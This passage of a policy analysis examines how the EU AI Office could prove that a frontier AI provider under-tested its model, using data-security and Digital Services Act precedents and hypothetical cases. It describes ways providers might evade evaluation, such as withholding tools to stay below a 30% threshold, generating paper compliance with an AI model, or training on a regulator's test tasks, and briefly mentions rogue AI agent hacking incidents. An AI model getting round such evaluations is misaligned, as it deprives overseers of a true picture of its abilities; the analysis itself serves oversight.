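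The regulator added that none of these would have involved excessive cost or technical barriers. Some were already available in the Microsoft operating system the airline used. This made the case much easier to prove, because the regulator only had to show that the airline lacked affordable, familiar protections relevant to the attack. It didn't have to identify the most advanced security in the industry.

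A regulator can also fine a company when no attacker has done any damage. In September 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million after the company stored some users' passwords in plain text on its internal systems. Meta had found the problem itself and told the regulator in 2019, and the passwords had not become available to outsiders. The regulator found that Meta had failed to secure the passwords appropriately and had broken the rules on reporting and documenting the incident.

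The Meta case is encouraging for AI regulators, who want to act before anyone gets hurt. But it took more than five years and began when the company itself discovered the problem. It also involved one of the most settled rules in computing, which is not to store passwords in readable form.

Both companies fell short of the generally recognised rules of technology, the lowest level on the scale from the Kalkar decision, so neither fine depended on the distinction between common practice and the forefront of the field.

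### Can a company object that nobody told it the rules?

The United States has no general federal law on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention passwords, firewalls or computers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

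In 2012, the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham under this statute after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and had failed to put firewalls at critical points in its network. It also alleged that at least one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros.

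Wyndham objected that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required, so it would be unfair to hold Wyndham liable for not following them. An AI provider could raise the same fair-notice objection to the phrase "at least state-of-the-art".

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's objection in August 2015. A company can demand a great deal of notice when an agency asks the court to defer to the agency's own reading of a rule. Because Wyndham had argued that no such reading existed, the court asked only whether the company could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute itself.

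The court thought Wyndham could have known that its security might break the law. The statute requires weighing costs against benefits, and a company can estimate how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and what better security would cost. If the FTC's allegations were true, this was not a close case, because Wyndham had used no firewall at critical points and must have known after the second attack that its security was failing. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of these practices. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases, but held that companies weren't entitled to a rule precise enough to eliminate them.

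The court ruled at an early stage, so it assumed the allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. Wyndham settled in December 2015 without a fine. It agreed to maintain a security programme for 20 years and have annual audits under the payment card industry's security standard.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Cantoni v France* (1996). A supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell complained that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The court disagreed, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially when they are professionals who can be expected to take particular care in judging the risks of their work. Companies that build frontier models have lawyers and some of the world's leading experts on model testing.

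How well the fair-notice objection works therefore depends on how far the company fell short:

| What an AI provider did | Strength of a fair-notice objection |
|---|---|
| Tested only the customer version, which refused most of the hacking tasks | Very weak, because the Code requires elicitation and lists techniques |
| Allowed one attempt per task when its risk scenario involved patient attackers | Weak, because elicitation must match those attackers |
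| Kept using a benchmark for months after its maker withdrew it | Fairly weak, because the provider could have known |
| Left out a technique from a paper published the week before | Strong, because experts had not had time to confirm it |

Signatories would have a weaker argument than Wyndham did that the standard was unclear. They chose to sign the Code, and its appendix sets out what evaluations should include. They can also raise unclear points in the Signatory Taskforce before the AI Office investigates anyone. A company that hasn't signed can make the argument more plausibly, since it has only the Act's undefined phrase to go on. But even that company would struggle to explain why it had done no elicitation at all.

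This answer to the objection is convincing but doesn't help much with the most demanding part of the standard. If the AI Office acted only where notice was beyond doubt, it would enforce something closer to best practice, which is less than the Code requires.

### Why a vague law can stand and a vague order can fall

A second American case, *LabMD v FTC*, involved a small laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. LabMD's compliance programme banned file-sharing software on its computers, according to Business Law Today's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*. An employee had installed such a program anyway, which made a file with information about some 9,300 patients available to the program's other users. A security firm downloaded the file in 2008 and later gave it to the FTC.

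The FTC began proceedings against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency hadn't proved that the company's security had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The full Commission reversed his decision in 2016. It reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even when its probability is low, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains. The argument for regulating rare catastrophes from AI is the same, but the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals decided the case without settling whether the Commission's reasoning was right.

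The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' personal information (quoted by the law firm Hunton). On 6 June 2018, the Eleventh Circuit struck the order down because it didn't tell LabMD to stop any specific act but required the company to rebuild its whole programme to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice (Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018)).

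The judges illustrated the problem with an imaginary dispute. Suppose LabMD sets up a data security programme and the FTC goes to court because the programme lacks a certain measure, which the order doesn't mention. Expert witnesses for the two sides disagree about whether a reasonable programme would include it. The judge can't find that LabMD disobeyed the order unless she first adds the measure to it, and after a few such disputes she would be running the company's data security.

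The two decisions are compatible because they deal with different stages of enforcement. Wyndham concerned whether the FTC could sue a company under a general law for what it had already done, while LabMD concerned what the FTC could order a company to do next. A vague law becomes more precise when a court applies it to known facts after hearing both sides. An order is supposed to come after that argument, and a company that disobeys one can face heavy penalties, so the text has to make clear what would count as disobedience. The Eleventh Circuit also seemingly avoided a conflict with Wyndham by leaving open whether LabMD's conduct was unfair, as the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy points out.

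A legislature can therefore write an open duty, as long as the regulator turns it into concrete instructions when it orders a company to act. For AI evaluations, the difference might look like this:

| Order that repeats the standard | Order that a court could enforce |
|---|---|
| Use state-of-the-art elicitation | Repeat the intrusion test on the version without refusals, with at least ten attempts per task, and submit the logs by 1 March |
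| Make the benchmark more valid | Replace the 40 tasks whose solutions were in the training data |
| Give external evaluators adequate time | Give the evaluator access to the final version for at least 20 business days |

LabMD is an American decision about one agency's orders, so it doesn't bind the AI Office. The advice to set specific requirements is still good, because a dispute over whether a provider allowed ten attempts is easy to settle.

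But a specific order goes out of date. Ten attempts, for example, might be more than enough in March and too few by September. The AI Office could avoid this by limiting each order to one test of one model and relying on the general duty for everything after that. The Wyndham settlement instead relied on an outside standard that the card industry revises. AI evaluation doesn't yet have an equally established standard.

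A law-firm commentary on Mondaq noted that the LabMD decision could have large consequences, particularly if the FTC made its orders more specific. The FTC did so from 2019, when its data-security orders began to include measures such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. The orders still required a comprehensive programme suited to the company's risks, so the agency kept the open standard and added a list of minimum measures to it.

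### Judging a company's assessment of its own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the closest precedent for the Code. Online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate the risks. As under the Code, the company assesses itself and the Commission reviews the result. The law doesn't refer to the state of the art, so the Commission has to decide what counts as a diligent assessment. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

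Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, was the first company fined for a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (28 May 2026) identifies three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and didn't properly assess whether its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread those products further.

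The Commission could see the first fault in the document, but it needed outside evidence to show that Temu had underestimated the risk. It had an independent organisation buy products on Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys had dangerous chemicals or parts that could come off and choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

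Inspectors can show that an assessment is too optimistic with only a few purchases. Suppose a platform claims that 1 in 100 of its chargers is unsafe, and inspectors buy 20 at random. If the claim were true, three or more would fail only about one time in 1,000. Inspectors who find ten unsafe chargers can conclude that the claim is wrong without knowing the exact rate. This works only if the selection is random, since picking the most suspicious listings will turn up more faults.

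The Commission used the unsafe products as evidence that Temu's risk assessment was wrong, and the general sources Temu had used helped explain why. The products weren't its whole case, because a marketplace can assess its risks well and still have some illegal goods. The Commission didn't have to prove that a particular charger had injured anyone.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). AI providers would probably make a similar argument, since they may have replaced a model by the time a regulator finishes examining how they tested it.

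On 20 July 2026, the Commission fined another Chinese marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. This fine covered both a poor assessment and poor measures against the risks, whereas Temu's covered the assessment alone. The Commission found three main faults in AliExpress's assessment, according to a summary by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain:

- AliExpress hadn't realistically compared the number of its human moderators with their workload, and it overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products.
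- It hadn't adequately assessed how its recommendations and advertising spread illegal products. In the Commission's own tests, the platform recommended or advertised many such products before removing them.
- It relied on a single quantitative indicator, which didn't properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or coming back in a similar form.

The third finding is especially relevant to AI. A platform can accurately count the listings it removed last month without knowing how many it missed. Similarly, a provider can accurately report that its model solved 20% of the tasks without having measured what the model could do with better tools. The mistake is to use either number as evidence of something it doesn't measure. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* concludes that companies should check whether their data support each claim they make about how well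 a safeguard works.

The first finding also means that a regulator can challenge a company's staffing. The Code requires enough people, time and computing power for evaluations, and a provider might regard how much to allocate as a business decision. The AliExpress decision suggests that the Commission will examine such decisions when a company relies on them to claim that a risk is under control.

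The Commission counted the novelty of the Digital Services Act in AliExpress's favour when it set the fine. Regulators can compromise on fair notice in this way, by finding that a company broke an open duty but reducing the fine because the duty was new. The finding still gives other companies a clearer idea of what the duty requires. The first AI provider to face a fine for its evaluations will surely ask for the same treatment, and the second will have a weaker claim to it because the duty will be less new.

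### Where the two cases stand in December 2026

The Commission has each company propose an action plan rather than dictating a full remedy. A board of national regulators gives its opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the plan and how long the company has to carry it out. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can impose further penalties that build up over time.

The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures, including a risk analysis tailored to the platform and "reliable metrics" to measure whether Temu's safeguards work. Temu has until late February 2027 to produce an interim assessment.

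This procedure deals with part of the problem in LabMD, because the company writes down what it will do and the regulator can hold it to that. It resembles the American state laws that make developers follow their own Frameworks, except that the Commission must approve the text first. But "reliable metrics" is about as open as "reasonable security". Unless the full plan specifies the metrics, the Commission and Temu could be arguing about the same question again next year.

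On 17 November, the Commission also preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigators found that Temu requires sellers to provide test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it receives. Temu also penalises individual shops rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who loses one shop can keep selling through others. Temu can still reply to these findings.

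AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan. If it used all of that time and the later steps also take as long as the law allows, the Commission's decision on the plan is due around 20 December. After the fine, it was unclear whether the company would appeal. DW reported that it planned to, while *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that it was reviewing its options. The EU courts have not yet ruled on how good an assessment must be to count as diligent, so both decisions represent the Commission's view of the law.

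The Commission took 19 months from opening its formal investigation of Temu to fining it, and 28 months for AliExpress. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. An investigation as long as the Commission's could end with a decision about a model that hardly anyone still uses, tested with methods that have since been abandoned. The decision could still be useful if it identified a mistake that providers might repeat, such as testing only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests.

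### How close are these precedents to AI evaluation?

| Case | Type of duty | Proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian revenue agency, 2023 | Security appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art | Organisation must prove its measures were appropriate | National court must examine the measures; a breach alone is not enough |
| British Airways, 2020 | Same | Hack, and a list of ordinary measures it lacked | £20 million fine |
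| Meta, 2024 | Same, plus duties to report and document | Company's own discovery of readable passwords | €91 million fine |
| Wyndham, 2015 | No unfair practices | Three hacks and alleged basic failures, not tested at trial | Fair-notice objection failed; settlement |
| LabMD, 2018 | Order to maintain reasonable security | Leaked file; court assumed the practice was unfair | Order unenforceable |
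| Temu, 2026 | Diligent assessment of systemic risks | The assessment itself, test purchases and official data | €200 million fine; action plan accepted |
| AliExpress, 2026 | Diligent assessment and effective measures | The assessments, company data and the Commission's tests | €550 million fine |

AI evaluation most resembles the two marketplace cases because the provider writes the assessment, knows far more than the regulator and has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. The assessment can also be used as evidence against the provider. If a Model Report relied on general research about language models and included hardly any tests of the provider's own model, the AI Office could make the same criticism that the Commission made of Temu.

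The main difference is that a bad evaluation usually has no visible consequence. Every data-security case in the table began with exposed data, whether hackers, a security firm or the company itself found the problem, so the regulator knew which company to investigate and often which part of its systems to examine. When a provider under-elicits its model, the model gets a low score, goes on sale and looks the same as a model that really is safe. If an attack eventually exposes the mistake, that attack may be the catastrophe the evaluation was meant to prevent.

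The marketplace cases offer a partial substitute. The consumer organisation BEUC filed complaints against Temu in May 2024, five months before the Commission opened its investigation, and published its own product tests in February 2025. Similarly, an academic team might get an AI model to complete intrusions that its provider had reported it couldn't. Even one success would disprove the provider's claim. It wouldn't prove that the provider's tests had been below standard, just as a hack didn't prove the Bulgarian agency's security inadequate, because the team might have used a technique that didn't exist when the provider ran its tests. The result would still give the AI Office a starting point for an inquiry.

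Outside testers face more obstacles with AI models than with chargers. A tester can buy a charger on Temu without telling the company and get the same product as any other customer. But the version of a model that is most useful for testing, the one without refusals, isn't for sale. An outsider who fails to get dangerous help from the public version learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying abilities. To test those abilities, the regulator needs the provider's cooperation or its own powers to demand access.

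An inspector can check a charger against an existing electrical safety standard, and most security experts would agree that nobody should store passwords in plain text. Few such settled standards exist for elicitation. An expert for the AI Office might testify that 50 attempts per task were necessary, and an expert for the provider might reply that ten were plenty. Under industrial pollution law, officials and industry avoid some of these disputes by first agreeing on the best available techniques, but nobody has done this for model evaluations.

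None of the fines in the table depended on that kind of disagreement. British Airways lacked ordinary login protection, Meta stored passwords in readable form, and Temu assessed a shop without enough evidence about what the shop sold. These precedents strongly support action against a provider that skips elicitation, ignores its own logs or tests the wrong version of a model. They give much less support for action against a provider that ran a competent evaluation using last year's methods, which is the case where "at least state-of-the-art" would require more than best practice.

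## How would a regulator prove a breach of the EU duty?

The European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the Code itself. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can impose a fine only if the provider infringes "the relevant provisions of this Regulation" or fails to cooperate with the Commission. For evaluations, the relevant provision is Article 55, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, including companies that refused to sign the Code.

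The Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues describe it as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but recognise that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence". In theory, a signatory could carry out every measure and still infringe Article 55. The Commission would have trouble calling that signatory negligent, because it has confirmed that the Code is adequate.

The AI Office is more likely to face a signatory that has fallen short of Measure 3.2, the Code's rule on evaluations. The Office must show both the shortfall and that it infringed Article 55. The signatory can admit the shortfall but argue that its tests still used "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is all the Act requires. The Office would reply that the Code explains what those words mean, and that the company accepted the explanation when it signed. This reply is strong for the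 core of the measure, such as elicitation and valid results, but weaker for details like the example of 20 business days, which nobody could derive from the Act.

### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

| Route | Legal effect | What the AI Office examines |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Helps to demonstrate compliance, but not conclusively | Whether the signatory did what the Code requires |
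| Harmonised standard | Presumption of compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty | Whether the provider followed the standard, once one exists |
| Other adequate means | None until the provider has demonstrated them | Whether the provider's own methods satisfy Article 55 |

The European Commission (2025) published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. In them, it promises to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. It may also reduce a fine if the company has carried out its commitments.

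A company outside the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The guidelines suggest doing this with a "gap analysis", so a company like Meta can reject the Code and still end up comparing its measures with the Code's one by one. If it admits in the analysis that it gave its model fewer tools than the Code would require, the AI Office will know to investigate that gap. The guidelines also say that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

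The word "demonstrate" also affects who has to prove what. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act. But if a provider outside the Code sends the AI Office nothing, the Commission could argue that this alone infringes Article 55(2), without proving anything about the quality of the provider's tests. If the provider sends a serious explanation, the Commission has to show what is wrong with it.

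The Commission could strengthen the Code's position by approving it in an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity within the Union". Approval would go further than the finding that the Code is adequate. If harmonised standards are late or poor, the Commission can also adopt its own common specifications.

The date of a model's release matters too. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty has covered newer models from the start, although the Commission couldn't enforce it in the first year. According to the guidelines, the Commission will fine providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A provider that tested a new model badly in March 2026 could therefore be fined from August if it hadn't repeated the tests properly, but one that had done so by July has a good argument against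 a fine.

### What the AI Office can demand

The easiest power to use is a written request for information. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. With one request, the AI Office could obtain a signatory's test logs, its detailed description of the evaluations and its recorded reasons for choosing them.

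Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. To assess compliance, it must first request information under Article 91, and it may evaluate the model only if that information is insufficient. It can skip this step when it investigates systemic risks at EU level, for instance after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The two grounds overlap, because a model whose hacking ability nobody has measured properly may well pose such a risk.

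The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for all the levels of access that the provider's own employees have, which would include any version of the model that does not refuse requests.

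The Commission can also set a minimum speed for this access. Without one, a provider could delay a test by weeks without refusing access. For example, five attempts at each of 500 hacking tasks make 2,500 runs, and if each run takes 200 requests to the model, the test needs 500,000 requests. That takes about six days at 60 requests a minute, but about 35 days at ten a minute.

The provider may also have to switch off any logging of what the Commission does. Otherwise the provider could read the Commission's test tasks and train its next model to pass them.

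### The missing power to order a new test

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. The Commission can also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply with these requests.

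Article 55 is missing from that list. The Commission therefore has no express power to order a provider to repeat a poor evaluation, which is the most obvious remedy. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a provider would argue that the Commission can't correct it by reading in a power that carries fines.

The Commission can get around the problem by running the test itself, or by fining the provider for the original infringement and expecting it to retest to avoid another fine. It can also threaten to restrict the model until the provider has tested it properly, though a court might find this disproportionate if nothing else suggested that the model was dangerous.

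The least confrontational option is a structured dialogue, in which the provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. Article 93 mentions only commitments on "mitigation measures", so a provider would have to agree that better testing counts as one. The commitments should state the number of tasks, attempts and days, or they could be too vague to enforce, like the order against LabMD.

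The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

### How large could the fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

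| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the infringement's seriousness and duration, so it would rarely have grounds to impose the maximum.

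The largest company might still be tempted to skip the tests. If a new model would earn it €1 billion a year, a delay of 20 business days, or about four weeks, would cost it roughly €77 million in sales. A company that cared only about money and expected the maximum fine of €600 million would gain by skipping the tests unless the chance of a fine was above about 13%. If it expected a fine of €100 million, the chance would have to be above 77% to deter it. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often the AI Office can prove a case.

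The Commission must also find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". In a data protection case in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew. If the Court applied this test to the AI Act, the Commission would not need evidence, such as an internal email, that the provider knew it was breaching the duty.

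Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes with evidence. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A missing elicitation record

In a hypothetical case, a signatory's Model Report gives a score of 20% on 500 intrusion tasks and states only that testers "used appropriate elicitation techniques". The AI Office asks for the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the reasons for these choices. The signatory answers that it has no record of any of these.

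That answer is most of the evidence the AI Office needs. The Code requires signatories to describe their elicitation in the Model Report and to record their reasons for choosing a method. The Act requires providers to document adversarial testing, and its Annex XI requires them to describe their evaluation strategies. The AI Office can compare the file with these requirements without consulting an expert or accessing the model.

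The signatory will probably say that its engineers did the work but never wrote it down. If true, that is a defence to a charge of poor testing, but not to one of missing documentation. The signatory might also cite the Code's recital on proportionality, which says that documentation should be as detailed as the risk warrants. That could justify two pages instead of 40 for a weak model, but hardly the absence of any record for a model whose hacking ability the signatory itself treats as a systemic risk.

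A better defence is that the Act never mentions "elicitation", so a provider without an elicitation record breaches only the Code. The AI Office would reply, probably successfully, that a test description must include the number of attempts and the tools used, because the score means little without them.

Negligence is easy to show because the signatory had promised to keep the record and had the Code's list of what to include. Intent would require more evidence, such as a manager's instruction to delete the logs, but the Commission doesn't need to prove intent to impose a fine.

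Other providers may learn from such a case only that they need a document. A provider can have a language model write 40 pages about elicitation in a few minutes and avoid the charge without improving its tests. This kind of paper compliance is the main weakness of rules whose breach is easy to prove.

The AI Office can make records harder to fake by asking for evidence that is difficult to produce afterwards. For example, a provider that attempts each of 500 tasks five times will have timestamped logs of 2,500 runs and a bill for the computing power. If the provider reports five attempts per task but the logs show only 500 runs, the report is false. Giving misleading information in reply to a request is a separate ground for a fine, so a provider that invents a record takes a greater risk than one that admits it has none. The EU Court's judgment on the Bulgarian revenue agency supports this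 approach because it requires courts to examine what an organisation did in practice, not just its written policies.

A regulator can find false records by checking the logs, but can't identify useless tests that way, because a provider could run all 2,500 attempts with a badly written prompt and document every one honestly.

### Fewer tools than the product offers

Suppose another signatory sells a coding agent that has a command line and a web browser and can work on one job for eight hours. In the hacking tests, the same model had only the command line and had to stop after 30 minutes. It solved 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%, below the 30% at which the company's Framework calls for stronger safeguards.

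Under the Code, elicitation must match the way people are likely to use the model. The AI Office can find the product's features on the company's website and request the test settings. It also needs planning documents or emails showing that the company already intended to offer the browser and the long jobs when it ran the test. The company may have recorded the problem itself, because its regular Framework assessments must list any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them.

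The comparison proves that the test fell short of the Code, but not how much the shortfall mattered. If the model solves 62 of the 200 tasks (31%) with its full set of tools, the company has sold it without the safeguards its own rules required. If it solves 26 (13%), a large fine would be hard to justify.

To find out, someone has to run the test again. Article 91 covers "information", and the company could argue that this means information it already has, not the results of new experiments. The company may volunteer to repeat the test if it expects a harmless result. If it refuses, the AI Office can say that the available information is insufficient and use Article 92 to run the test itself.

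The company's best defence is that it left out the browser to keep a hacking agent off the live internet, which testers have good reason to do after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The AI Office could answer that saved copies of web pages would have been a safe substitute. The defence also doesn't explain the 30-minute limit.

Alternatively, the company could argue that it made up for the missing tools, for example by training the model further on hacking tasks. The Code's recital on innovation supports alternative methods if a provider can "demonstrate equal or superior" results. The company would need a trial showing that the extra training brought out at least as much ability as the browser and the longer jobs would have.

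The company designed both the product and the test, so it can't plausibly claim that it was unaware of the difference between them. If it has no recorded reason for that difference, the AI Office should be able to show negligence. A message telling testers to leave out the browser because it "pushes us over 30%" would show intent.

The case is harder to prove if the company wrote down a reason at the time. Suppose it recorded that longer runs made no difference in a pilot of 20 tasks. If longer runs would have added 19 percentage points, the chance of seeing no extra successes in 20 randomly chosen tasks is 0.81^20, or about 1.5%, so a genuine pilot would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The AI Office should ask for the pilot's logs and, if they are genuine, should probably drop that part of the charge.

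The AI Office has to prove one more thing if the company hasn't signed the Code. The Act doesn't explicitly require tests to match the product, so the AI Office would have to show that matching them is part of the state of the art. It could cite the Code and other providers' practices. It could also argue that testing a weaker configuration isn't an evaluation of the model the company sells.

### A method four months out of date

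A third provider does nearly everything right. In July, it tests its model without refusals, with good tools and five attempts per task, and keeps a full record. The model scores 22%, below the 30% tier. But the provider didn't try a method, like the one discussed earlier, in which a second model advises on each new attempt. A university team had published it in March, and by mid-May two other groups had confirmed that it raised scores by about 20 percentage points.

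The AI Office would have to show that the new method belonged to the state of the art by July, that the provider's own method did not, and that the provider knew this or should have known. It can ask the scientific panel about the state of the field, but somebody has to try the new method on this particular model to learn whether it would have worked. The July version of the model may no longer exist by then, since the Code's ten-year retention rule covers documentation rather than the model itself.

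The provider could reasonably reply that two months is a short time for a field to accept a finding, especially if the confirming groups used smaller models, and that the phrase "standardised protocols" in Article 55 suggests something more settled than a paper from March. It could also quote the guidelines in which the Commission concedes that external evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent and promises to take this into account. That passage concerns external evaluators, but if the specialists can't agree on a method, a provider can fairly ask how it should have identified the best one.

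The provider can't rely on the exception for less advanced methods that conclusively rule out a risk, because a better method might add 20 points to the model's score.

Hindsight is especially dangerous with this charge. Suppose researchers published ten new elicitation methods that spring, all with impressive results, but only three held up. In July, the provider would not have known which three. If each method took an engineer two weeks to try, testing all ten would have taken 20 weeks. An expert looking back two years later would remember the three that held up and wonder how anyone could have missed them.

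The delay can be much longer than two years. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The AI Office can reduce hindsight bias by setting a cut-off date of the day the provider ran its evaluation. Its experts would see only the papers, code and test results that existed by then, and they would rank the methods before learning which ones later succeeded. Any new test of the model would also use only tools available by that date.

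Other signatories' Model Reports would be especially useful because they show what competitors were doing in the same months, but they are confidential. The implementing regulation partly solves this by letting named outside lawyers and technical experts read the full file on the accused provider's behalf, while the provider gets redacted copies. The provider may therefore have to defend its method when its own engineers can't see the rival method that the AI Office considers better. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts.

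A secret evaluation method would do little to help the AI Office prove a breach, because a provider isn't negligent for failing to use a method it could not have known about.

Negligence is easier to prove if someone warned the provider. In June, the AI Office could have sent it the paper and asked in a structured dialogue whether it planned to try the method. A provider that ignored the question and tested in July as before would have trouble claiming it was unaware of the method. The AI Office could do this routinely, with little work beyond reading new papers.

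Intent is almost impossible to prove unless the provider tried the method, saw a score of 42% and left out the result. In that case, the AI Office should charge the provider with concealing a relevant result, which is much easier to prove than intent.

If the method is public, the AI Office could also bring a charge that is easier to prove, because the Code requires elicitation to match what the relevant attackers could do. The Office would have to show that the method works on the model and that the attackers in the provider's own risk scenario could have used it, but not that the field had accepted it by July.

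### Why some breaches are harder to prove

These cases involve three kinds of failing. The table lists them from the easiest to the hardest to prove.

| Failing | What the AI Office has to decide | Who can judge it | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Did the provider do the work and record it? | A lawyer with the file | Easy to show |
| Unreasoned choice | Did the provider have a good reason to do less? | An engineer who compares the two set-ups | Likely if no reason is on file |
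| Wrong judgement about the forefront | Had a better method become established by that date? | Specialists, who may disagree | Doubtful without an earlier warning |

The order depends on how much of the standard is already written down. The Code lists the records a signatory must keep, and the company's own product shows which tools the model needs, but nobody has written down which method was best in July.

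Once a provider records a plausible reason for using fewer tools, the AI Office has to dispute that reason and can no longer point to the lack of one. Guidance can have the opposite effect. If the AI Office announced that providers must try a particular method from September, failing to try it in October would be a missing step that the AI Office could point to.

How easily a breach can be proved has little to do with how dangerous it is. A provider may have tested its model very well without keeping a record, and complete records don't rule out that a provider missed a dangerous capability. An AI Office that wanted to win many cases quickly would pursue the providers without records.

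### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer. At the end of July, both companies told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official left open whether a more formal inquiry would follow.

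Within four weeks of its powers taking effect, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026). Borak called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

Fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety than about copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients were not named publicly. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.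 On this account, the figure of 30 applies only to the copyright inquiry, and the number of companies that had to explain their testing was not public.

The questions about external evaluations are closest to the Code's standard. They are also a sensible place for the AI Office to start, because it can check whether an evaluator took part, how much time it had and what access it received, without deciding whether the evaluator's method was the best available.

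Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests in an interview. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. A company that didn't receive a letter may therefore have answered the questions earlier.

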